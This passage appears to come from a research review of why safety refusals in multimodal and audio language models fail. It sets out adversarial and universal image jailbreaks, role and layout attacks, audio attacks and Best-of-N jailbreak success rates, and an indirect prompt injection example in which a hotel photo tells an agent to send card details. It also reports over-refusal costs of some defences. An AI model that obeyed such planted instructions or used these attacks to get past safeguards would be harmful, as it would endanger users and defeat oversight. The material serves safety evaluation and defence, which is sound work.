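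Reducing the margin also didn't always change the answer. Removing the direction lowered the margin by broadly similar amounts in all four models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with larger margins, which may explain part of the difference, and in such models a shift along one direction may not be enough to undo a refusal.

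### Measuring the shift and moving the state back

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that images and other non-text inputs shift harmful and harmless requests closer together along the refusal direction. The larger the shift, the harder the two kinds are to separate and the more often attacks succeed. Counteracting the shift inside the model, without retraining it, restored the separation and made the model safer. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation that the shift weakens safety.

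The shift can also point towards refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that both harmful and harmless images produced states well towards refusal in Gemma 3. Yet when asked to caption the images, Gemma 3 refused only 18.2% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so being in such a state was not enough to make it refuse. All the images added a large shared component to the model's states, which obscured the difference between the two groups.

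To remove this component, D'Incà and colleagues gave each model randomly coloured images, averaged the resulting states and subtracted that average from the state for each real image. If the corrected state still pointed towards refusal, they pushed it further in that direction. They derived the refusal direction entirely from text, as *VLM-Guard* (2025) also does. The table shows how often each model refused to caption an image before and after the correction.

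| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Without the subtraction, the same push made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of harmless images, so the shared component was a real obstacle. But the push would probably have increased refusals whatever had caused the original failures, so the table doesn't show that displacement caused all of them. The correction also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, an exam with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models kept theirs.

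A correction can make a model better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, or it can just make the model readier to refuse. A standard formula from signal detection theory helps distinguish the two:

separation = z(refusal rate on harmful inputs) − z(refusal rate on harmless inputs)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Qwen3-VL's separation rose from about 2.0 to 2.8, so it got better at telling the images apart. Gemma 3's went from about 2.2 to 2.1, which suggests that it mainly became more likely to refuse. These are rough estimates, because before the correction each model had refused only about five of roughly 5,000 harmless images.

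Developers can also try to prevent the shift. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.71 across five models between the overall distance separating image and text states and the rate of unsafe answers. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence by itself.

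Their experiment is more informative. They trained LLaVA-1.5's adapter to bring image states closer to text states, without using any safety data, and the average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. That closed about 15% of the gap with Vicuna, the text-only model from which LLaVA was made, whose unsafe rate was 12.4%. The training helped most with real photographs related to the request, where the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, and barely helped when the image contained the harmful request as writing (59.0% to 58.8%). The results may be uneven because overall distance includes movement at right angles to the refusal direction, which doesn't affect the score.

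### When later training weakens refusals

Training a language model to process images can weaken its refusals even when there is no image to shift its internal state. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested Vicuna and the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on typed requests from XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the harmful requests, and LLaVA 26.5%.

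LLaVA also answered more of the harmless requests, 91.2% against 74.0% for Vicuna. By the formula above, the two models separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well, with scores of 1.98 for LLaVA and 1.95 for Vicuna. Image training seems to have made the model more likely to answer any request without making it worse at recognising harmful ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

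Part of the cause was harmful material in LLaVA's training data, where an automatic classifier flagged 247 examples. After the researchers removed these and retrained the model, it still failed to refuse 22.5% of the harmful requests, so most of the loss in safety remained. In a larger version of LLaVA, the same change lowered the failure rate from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to the 5.5% of its original language model. However, the larger model's initial rise from 5.5% to 10.0% amounted to only nine requests.

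*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) found that further training on harmless recordings can greatly weaken a model's safety training. The researchers trained three audio models on ordinary spoken questions and answers, then tested them with harmful spoken requests. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on the quarter of the recordings whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%. The audio encoder stayed the same throughout, so the damage didn't come from a change in how it represented the requests.

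Roh and colleagues then trained two of the models on either the recordings or their transcripts, again using the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. The table shows the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests.

| Model | Before | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

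They attribute the opposite results to the adapters. Audio Flamingo 3's adapter compresses sound into a narrow range of internal states far from those of text, so training on sound weakens refusals that were already fragile in that range. Qwen2.5-Omni's design passes sound through with little change, so spoken and written requests produce similar states, and training on text affects both. This explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. A developer who trains a voice model further, even on harmless text, has to repeat the spoken refusal tests.

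Roh and colleagues argue that the models could still detect harmful requests but stopped refusing them. After training on recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's refusal scores fell sharply in its late layers. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful answers close to zero in all three models. The evidence from internal states is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers calculated its refusal direction from 519 refusals and only one harmful answer.

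### Which explanation fits which model?

The shift and the damage are two of four explanations for why a model answers a request in speech or an image that it should refuse. More than one can apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The sound or image displaces the internal state | Moving the state back restores refusals without retraining |
| Later training damaged the refusals | The model refuses fewer typed requests than its original language model |
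| The model doesn't recognise the harm | It can't identify the danger when asked, but refuses once someone states the danger in writing |
| The safety training included too little sound or too few images | Adding such examples helps more than adding written examples of the same harms |

An evaluator could estimate how much each of the first three causes contributes by giving the same harmful requests to a model at different stages. Suppose the original language model gives harmful answers to 5% of typed requests. After image training, it gives harmful answers to 15% of the same typed requests, and to 45% when each comes with an image. Image training then accounts for 10 percentage points of the increase and the images for the other 30. If moving the model's internal state back lowers the 45% to 20%, displacement explains 25 of those 30 points. Asking the model what is dangerous about the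 requests it still answers harmfully would show whether it had missed the harm. The evaluator would also need to test harmless requests, in case the correction made the model refuse more of everything.

Yang and colleagues compare Vicuna without images to LLaVA with images, so their 38-point gap can't be divided between the effect of the images and any damage from LLaVA's training. There is direct evidence of both causes in LLaVA. For Kimi-Audio, the rise to 87% clearly came from later training.

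When a spoken request is openly harmful, failure to recognise the harm is a poor explanation for why safety training doesn't carry over. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using Qwen2.5-Omni's internal state at every layer where they intervened, although the templates made this easier. This doesn't prove that the model used the information, since removing the direction that separated the two kinds of request at layer 8 barely affected its refusals. Recognition matters more when the sign of danger is a child's voice or a photograph of a neighbour's keypad. Even then, Wang and colleagues attribute some failures to models not acting on the cue or lacking the knowledge to respond correctly.

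The results also vary too much for one explanation to fit every model. Aloufi and colleagues found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken requests than to written ones, while Qwen2-Audio tended to do the opposite, though the differences were small.

All of this is consistent with a shortage of safety training data for speech and images. If a developer had trained the model to refuse a wide range of harmful recordings, it would matter less whether speech produced the same internal states as text.

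### Is safety training in text enough?

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether developers need images for safety training at all. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers. It minimises

−0.5 × L(harmful answers) + L(refusals) + L(normal answers)

Each L is larger when the model is less likely to give that kind of answer. The minus sign therefore pushes the model away from harmful answers, while the other two terms teach it to refuse harmful requests and to keep answering normal ones as before. The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training, which only shows the model the answers it should give. They changed only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, then attacked it with images and text together.

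| Method | Harmful training examples | Attack success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 75.7% | None |
| Unlearning | Text, many kinds of harm | 7.5% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning | Images and text, one kind of attack | 28.5% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusal training | Images and text, one kind of attack | 61.1% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusal training | Images and text, many kinds of attack | 7.9% | 14.3 hours |

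Unlearning in text also cut the success rate of attacks against LLaVA-1.6 from 54.9% to 2.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images. Their results support this, since training on either of the two broad datasets worked about equally well and training on the narrow one worked much worse. But the datasets contained different requests, and the broad text and broad image sets were used with different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using images instead of text.

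Unlearning may carry over unusually well because it also affects how the model continues its own answer. In the researchers' example, the unlearned model begins to go along with a harmful request about a picture and then declines. The words it has already written are text, whatever the input was, so training on text can still take effect after an image has shifted the model's initial state. If this is right, the result may not apply to training that only teaches a model to begin with a refusal.

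Text training also can't teach a model to spot a danger that only a picture shows. Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset, an early attempt to teach this, in response to the damage they found. Its training set has about 3,000 examples based on 2,000 images. Each harmless image comes with one acceptable request and one harmful one, so the model can't learn to refuse just because an image is present. For a harmful image, the example answer explains what is wrong with it. Training open models on this set reduced the success rate of several attacks to nearly zero.

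Newer equivalents exist for audio. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) trains Qwen audio models so that harmful and harmless questions become easier to separate in their internal states. In one of the models, the two had been mixed together. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes SEA, a method that trains a model on artificial states resembling those that malicious inputs would produce, so the developer doesn't need to collect harmful recordings.

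### What these fixes cost in needless refusals

Feng and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of two simple defences in ten open audio models. One was a guard model that screened the audio before the main model answered, and the other was a written instruction telling the model to be careful. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests and did not disguise the harmful ones.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
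|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Guard model | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Defensive instruction | 0.3% | 46.1% |

If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, the instruction would prevent about 0.7 harmful answers and cause about 290 extra refusals. There would probably be fewer extra refusals in everyday use, because few ordinary requests resemble those in a safety benchmark. The figures are still a reason for caution about Roh and colleagues' result, because a model that gives almost no harmful answers when given an instruction may be refusing nearly everything rather than applying what it learned about harm.

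Training a model or a filter for safety can also make the model too cautious. In tests by D'Incà and colleagues, a filter trained on harmful images made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of harmless images, but Qwen3-VL only 2.5%. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training on VLGuard made InternVL2-8B overly defensive and noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed as helpful as before. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to mixing its original training data with the safety examples.

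The method in *Reshaping Representation Space* also includes a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much during training. With the penalty, the rate of needless refusals rose by an average of 0.88 points across three audio models. Without it, the rate reached 9.14% in Qwen2-Audio, and the models were not significantly safer.

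## What do attacks through images show about safeguards tested on text?

A good refusal score in text is very weak evidence of how a model will respond to an image made to defeat its safeguards. Researchers with access to a model's weights can make a single image that gets it to answer many kinds of harmful request, and safety training in text does little to prevent this. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra are harder to attack this way because these images rarely work on models other than the one they were made for. But some image attacks don't require the weights, and the vision tests OpenAI describes seem to cover only some of those attacks.

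### How an adversarial image works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model misread it or misbehave. For an image, the standard formula is

choose δ to maximise log p(y | x, v + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here *v* is the original image as a list of numbers, δ is the change to each number, *x* is the typed request and *y* is the output the attacker wants. The formula gives the δ that makes *y* most likely without changing any number by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, most people wouldn't notice the change.

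The limit matters when the image has to look harmless to other people, as a photograph on a website would. Someone attacking a chatbot in their own session doesn't need to disguise the image, so it can look like coloured noise.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons why adversarial images are easy to make. An image contains many values, and they vary continuously. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change in each value would affect the output, then adjust all the values together. Words are harder to adjust because there is nothing halfway between "lamp" and "lamb". An attacker has to swap whole words, and a swap that looked promising in the calculation often doesn't help.

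The number of values matters because tiny effects add up. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. If the permitted change to each value raises the log-odds of the unwanted output by only 0.00001, all the changes together raise them by about 3.4, which makes the odds about 30 times as high. Real effects don't add up exactly like this, but this is roughly why a change that nobody can see may still control what a model writes.

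### The attacks of 2023

Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the automated text attacks of the time couldn't reliably defeat safety training, even where a brute-force search found an input that did. But altering an image easily made models produce profanity and other harmful output. The text safeguards had looked stronger than they were because the attacks on them were weak. Image tests can mislead in the same way, since a model may resist every attack only because the attacks tried were weak.

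*Visual Adversarial Examples* studied universal jailbreaks, in which one image works for many requests. Such an image makes misuse easier because one skilled person can make it and anyone using the same model can reuse it.

*FigStep* (2023) used a much simpler method, showing the model a picture of text. Anyone who can upload a file can try this. The tests of ten vision-language models discussed earlier showed that open models often fail to refuse when the harmful words are in an image, even if they reliably refuse typed requests.

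*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes an attack that needs access only to the vision encoder. The attack alters a harmless-looking image so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a harmful image, and it had a high success rate on several models. Encoders are often public even when the rest of a system isn't, so keeping the language model secret may not prevent such attacks.

### Do jailbreak images work on other models?

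Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. They optimised images against 30 of the models individually, and every image succeeded against its own model. The attacks took about as long to succeed whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. Safety training can make a model refuse typed requests, but it gave no noticeable protection against an image optimised for that model.

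The images then failed on the other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers also made single images to attack groups of eight models. Attacking a group was about as easy as attacking one model, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

The result was surprising because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers. Zou and colleagues had also found that adversarial text strings developed on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although later work questioned how well such strings transfer.

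Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between closely related models. They had Claude 3 Opus score answers for being both harmful and useful, and answers from the models they attacked directly scored about 87.5%.

| Target model | Effect of an image made on its relative |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, with extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Same model after two more passes through its training data | About 40%, compared with 30% without the attack |
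| Same components, trained in two stages instead of one | No effect |
| Closely resembles eight models attacked together | Near the maximum, except for the two-stage model |

The second row matters for developers who reuse old tests. Suppose a developer optimises a set of jailbreak images against one version of a model, trains the model further and runs the same images again. The success rate will probably fall sharply even if the new version is just as easy to attack with fresh images. The fall mostly shows that the model has changed, so the developer has to make new images against the new version to find out whether it is safer. A stored set of harmful questions can still be useful after an update.

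### What does this mean for closed models?

Attackers can't run the calculation on a model whose weights they don't have, so they make the image on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that the substitute has to be very similar to the target. That requirement protects a company that trains its own model from scratch much better than one that adapts an open model and keeps the result private, because attackers can download the open original. The protection would disappear if someone stole the weights.

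This evidence doesn't show that closed models are safe, though. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transfer attacks despite serious efforts, but they say explicitly that they don't claim such attacks are impossible. The models they used were also small by today's standards, built on language models such as Vicuna and Llama 2.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues reported more success in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (February 2025). They optimised a single image to make models begin their responses with a phrase of agreement or produce other unsafe content. The attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on certain models in the SafeBench benchmark. Images optimised against several models at once also worked on architectures they had not been optimised against.

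The two papers used different models, methods and measures of success, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Schaeffer and colleagues' score would not count a useless answer as a success, though a model may give one even after it begins by agreeing. The 93% is the highest figure for any model, so it isn't the chance that an image will work on a model the attacker has never seen. But the 2025 result still makes "images don't transfer" a poor safety argument for a closed model, especially if it is the only argument.

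A developer can test its own model without settling this dispute. It has the weights, so it can use them to make images that attack the model directly and see how bad the worst case is. If a strong direct attack fails, images transferred from other models are unlikely to do better. If a direct attack succeeds, the developer knows that it is relying on keeping the weights secret and on whatever filters surround the model.

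#### Attacks that leave the image alone

Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, found another weakness that attackers can exploit without altering the image or rewording the request. They can confuse the roles of user and assistant in the input, or change where the image sits relative to the text. The researchers tested eight such settings and found that combining them made the attacks stronger. The combined attacks also moved the model's internal state further from refusal, along the refusal direction described earlier.

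A standard text test would not detect this weakness, because it uses the usual layout for every request and has no image to move. The weakness should matter most for open models, whose users control the raw input. The operator of a closed service normally assembles the input, although an outside developer may have some control over the order of text and images.

This weakness also seems easier to fix. Shayegani and colleagues trained a model on both harmful and harmless requests in the altered layouts. The attacks then succeeded less often, and the model remained about as useful for ordinary requests.

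### How system cards test vision

OpenAI's image test for GPT-6 Astra uses disallowed requests that combine text and images. The score is the share of responses that a grader classifies as safe. OpenAI reports that Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a fall in the hate category was not statistically significant. The company first used this test for ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse and act on a computer.

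OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately from vision. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models. In another, the attacker adapts to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI runs both without the filters that protect the public product. The card doesn't say that either test uses images, and it describes no other test of the model's refusals that combines images with an attacker.

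In October, OpenAI again used separate sections for vision, jailbreaks and prompt injection in two documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an update on two less capable models in Astra's family, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Independent testing suggests that an average vision score can hide serious weaknesses even without optimised images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) criticises many existing evaluations for covering only one modality or a narrow class of attacks. The project's website gives GPT-5.2 the best result on the report's image benchmarks, at 92.14% safe. The models did well on requests that become dangerous only when text and image are combined, but scores fell as low as 44% on memes with implied, culturally specific harm. Models also sometimes gave dangerous practical details while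 appearing to offer a neutral analysis of a picture. These models are now several generations old and the rates may have improved, but a newer model's average could hide similar variation.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent sees

So far, the attacker has been the person using the model, but with an agent it can be someone else. Suppose a person asks an agent to book a hotel, and one of the hotel's photographs contains an instruction in small text to send the guest's card details to another address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attempt to take over an agent through content it comes across while working. The user's request is harmless, so a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests doesn't cover this attack.

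An agent that works from screenshots sees every page, including its ordinary text, as an image. It has to read the words on the screen to do its job, so a developer can't prevent attacks through images by making it ignore text in them. The agent has to distinguish information about the task from an attacker's instructions.

In OpenAI's internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red plants malicious instructions in outside content. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan also ran 1,810 curated attacks in coding, tool use and computer use against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

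If every attempt were independent and every scenario equally hard, the Gray Swan figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for Sol:

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

1 − (1 − 0.27)^(1/15) ≈ 2.1%

That is about a 3.5-fold improvement, whereas failures in the internal test fell about eighteenfold. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra's training included attacks more like those in the internal test. The tests differ in other ways too, but the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to attacks that OpenAI didn't anticipate.

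Neither result gives a separate rate for images. In coding and tool use, malicious instructions usually arrive as text, so the average could be low even if attacks through screenshots often succeed. In a hypothetical case where a fifth of the scenarios involved computer use and attackers succeeded in 5% of the others, an average of 8.5% would mean a success rate of 22.5% for computer use. A developer deploying an agent that works through a screen needs the actual rate for computer use.

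OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, with 16,600 malicious emails spread over 100 runs, and none succeeded. Emails within a run aren't independent, so it is safer to count runs, and zero successes in 100 runs is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of runs. Human testers found dots resistant to hidden instructions and attacks through attachments, but found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI addressed these weaknesses by changing the rules on when the agent must ask for permission.

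Such rules can help even when the model doesn't recognise an attack, because they give a person a chance to stop the action. In a separate test with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, giving Sol a confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The policy seems more useful for stopping transactions than for protecting information, at least with Astra. A person may also approve a malicious action if the confirmation request looks routine.

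### Would these tests catch the known weaknesses?

The table compares the weaknesses that researchers have found with the tests OpenAI describes for Astra.

| Weakness | What the attacker needs | Would the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image optimised against the whole model | The weights, or perhaps a very similar model | Probably not |
| Image optimised against the vision encoder | The encoder | Probably not |
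| Harmful request written inside a picture | Permission to upload a picture | Only if the image test includes such pictures |
| Changed roles or image position | Control over the layout of the input | Probably not |
| Instructions on a page or screen | A way to put content where the agent will look | Partly, but the results don't separate images from text |

For a closed model, images of text and instructions on a screen deserve the most attention because these attacks need no special access or skill. For an open model, anyone can optimise an image against the weights, so a developer should assume that someone will. The developer should also assume that users can remove any filters around the model.

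Two features of OpenAI's text tests would make an image test more informative. First, half of the fixed jailbreak prompts come from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI kept out of training, which helps show whether the model also resists new attacks. An image test could likewise keep one class of attack out of training. Second, OpenAI's adaptive attackers change their approach in response to the model, and an image attacker should be able to do the same.

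Evaluators could test how much it matters whether an agent receives a malicious instruction as text or in an image by putting the same instruction on a page in each form, in separate runs, and comparing how often the attacks succeed. If 2% of the text attacks and 5% of the image attacks succeeded, nearly 600 independent attempts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

All of these tests also need harmless images. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Similarly, an agent could appear to resist every malicious screenshot because it stops whenever a page contains an instruction, even an ordinary one like "enter your postcode".

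## What do attacks through sound show about safeguards tested on text?

A model that refuses a harmful request in writing may still answer a spoken version if someone keeps changing how it sounds. When researchers played ten open models 20 varied recordings of each harmful request, at least one recording got a harmful answer 46% of the time, compared with 7% for a single plain recording. A text refusal score doesn't measure this weakness. But some jailbreaks work better typed than spoken, so a developer can't estimate spoken safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the text score.

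### Early attacks on speech recognition

Researchers attacked voice systems years before those systems could hold a conversation. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted spoken commands so that people would struggle to understand them but phones would still carry them out. They played the commands from speakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, which correctly interpreted 60% of the distorted commands, compared with 85% of the normal ones.

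The distortion hid some commands from people better than others. Phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people understood it only 22% of the time. With "Call 911", people understood the distorted version 94% of the time and phones recognised it only 40% of the time. When the researchers knew how the recogniser worked internally, they could make commands that people couldn't understand at all.

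*DolphinAttack* (2017) sent voice commands on ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone's circuits turn back into audible frequencies. Siri, Alexa, Google Now and other assistants accepted the commands, and the researchers got an iPhone to start a video call. The attack needs special equipment close to the device. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives the attack's longest range as about 175 centimetres.

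Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered existing recordings instead, using the kind of optimisation described earlier for images. The altered recordings sounded almost the same as the originals, but the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed them as whatever phrase the researchers had chosen. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. The attacks needed full access to the recogniser and about an hour of computing per recording.

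#### Why playback through the air is harder

Carlini and Wagner gave their files directly to the recogniser. If someone plays a recording aloud, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort it before the recogniser receives it. A normal sentence is still easy to recognise after this, but a faint, precisely calculated change to the audio may no longer work.

Carlini and Wagner's changes were, on average, 31 decibels quieter than the original recording. As a rough comparison, speech reached the phones at about 88 decibels in the room used for *Hidden Voice Commands*, so a change that faint would have arrived at about 57. The room's background noise was 53 decibels, and the researchers raised it to 73 in some trials. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that most of Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when someone added random noise too quiet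 to notice. A later attack did work through the air, but it was tested only with music clips. Many hidden commands were also limited, working only with particular microphones and speakers, according to *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019).

These obstacles protect a smart speaker better than a chatbot. If a product accepts audio files, or sound sent directly by outside software, an attacker can deliver the exact recording without playing it aloud.

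#### Mishearing is different from giving harmful help

The early attacks made a device transcribe the wrong words or obey someone other than its owner. For example, a nearby video could switch a phone to airplane mode. The owner never gave that command, but it was harmless, so the attack didn't have to overcome a refusal. In a jailbreak, the model usually understands the request, and the attacker is often the user. The attack succeeds only if the model gives help that its training should have prevented. Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate therefore doesn't show how easily someone could jailbreak a voice model.

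The design of the voice system affects which text results still apply. In a cascaded system, an attacker who fools the recogniser can only change the text that the language model receives, so the model's refusal results for that text still apply. In an audio-native model, the sound also affects the model's internal state, so two recordings with the same transcript can get different responses.

### Four ways to attack an audio model

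Feng and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker changes. An attack on meaning changes the words, for example by wrapping the request in a story. An attack on acoustic style changes how someone says them, such as their accent or emotion. A signal attack alters the recording, by methods ranging from adding echo to optimising an adversarial example. A fourth class manipulates the model's internal representations of sound, which usually requires some access to its components. Feng and colleagues survey this class but don't test it.

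For the other three kinds of attack, they turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech and played them to ten open models. In the attacks on meaning, another language model rewrote each request once. In the style and signal attacks, they used 20 recordings of each request, including a plain one, and counted the attack as a success if any of the 20 got a harmful answer.

| Attack | Recordings per request | Success rate | Time per request |
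|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% | 3 seconds |
| Standard jailbreak wording, read aloud | 1 | 17.6% | 11 seconds |
| Role-play | 1 | 37.6% | 12 seconds |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 11 seconds |
| Varied style | 20 | 45.8% | 75 seconds |
| Varied signal | 20 | 22.3% | 58 seconds |

Role-play is the most efficient of these attacks, taking about 32 seconds of computing per harmful answer (time divided by success rate), compared with 163 seconds for varied style. But the extra time matters little to someone who badly wants one particular answer.

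The style result is weaker evidence about voices than it looks, because the recordings also varied in language. Only 283 of the 2,000 style recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages, so some of the successes may come from weaker safety training in those languages. The signal attack is better evidence that sound by itself can weaken a refusal, because it kept the English words and still raised the success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%. Repetition alone can't explain the increase, since the models were set to choose the most likely answer each time and would have responded to an identical recording in nearly the same way.

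The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | No attack | Role-play | Varied style | Varied signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 86% | 66% | 40% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 9% | 12% | 6% |

A written role-play test might have revealed Qwen3-Omni's main weakness, which was role-play. The same test could have been badly misleading for Audio Flamingo 3, which resisted role-play but was vulnerable to changes in the sound. MOSS-Audio's low attack success rates are less impressive than they seem, because it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

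### Why repeated random variation works

The simplified refusal score from earlier helps explain this. A harmful written request scored 7.8, and the model refused anything above 5. Suppose a spoken version also starts at 7.8, and random changes to the recording shift the score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. About 1% of the altered recordings then score below 5, so the model doesn't refuse them. An attacker can find one by repeatedly trying random changes, without knowing in advance which will work. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same recording may get a refusal once and an answer the next time.

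If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. Testing each request only once would give a refusal rate of 99%.

Real attempts don't accumulate this neatly, because some requests are much harder than others. A blunter request that starts at 9.5 would fall below 5 only about once in 11,000 recordings. The success rate across a set of requests is therefore the average of

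1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where *pᵢ* is the chance of success per attempt for request *i*. If a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the others have none, the average chance is still 1%. But after 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded with only about 10% of the requests, instead of 63%. A single-attempt test would give the same 99% refusal rate in both cases.

Feng and colleagues' results show a similar shortfall. If each of the 20 recordings had the plain recording's 7.1% chance of success, independently of the others, about 77% of requests would have succeeded with at least one recording. The actual figures were 45.8% and 22.3%. Some of the altered recordings may have been less effective than the plain one, but differences between requests and between models would also produce this pattern. Text attacks give more direct evidence that requests differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026)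 found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts.

Attempts can be linked in other ways too. An attacker may learn from failures and become more likely to succeed, or the service may notice the repetition and close the account.

#### The Best-of-N study

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) made the method well known. Human speakers recorded 159 harmful requests, and the researchers randomly varied features of the recordings such as speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, they got harmful answers to 59% of the requests from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% each from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's voice interface, and 87% from the open model DiVA. Adding a prepared opening to each request raised the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87%. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly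 of historical interest.

The researchers also compared playing varied recordings with playing the same one repeatedly. After 500 attempts, the varied recordings had succeeded three times as often against GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often against Gemini 1.5 Pro. But when the researchers replayed recordings that had worked, the models gave a harmful answer only about 15% of the time, so most of the successes were due to chance and few of the recordings worked reliably.

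Stored recordings can therefore mislead a developer even more easily than the stored jailbreak images discussed earlier. If a developer replays each successful recording once, about 85% will fail even if the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison requires running the whole search again on both versions of the model, with the same number of attempts.

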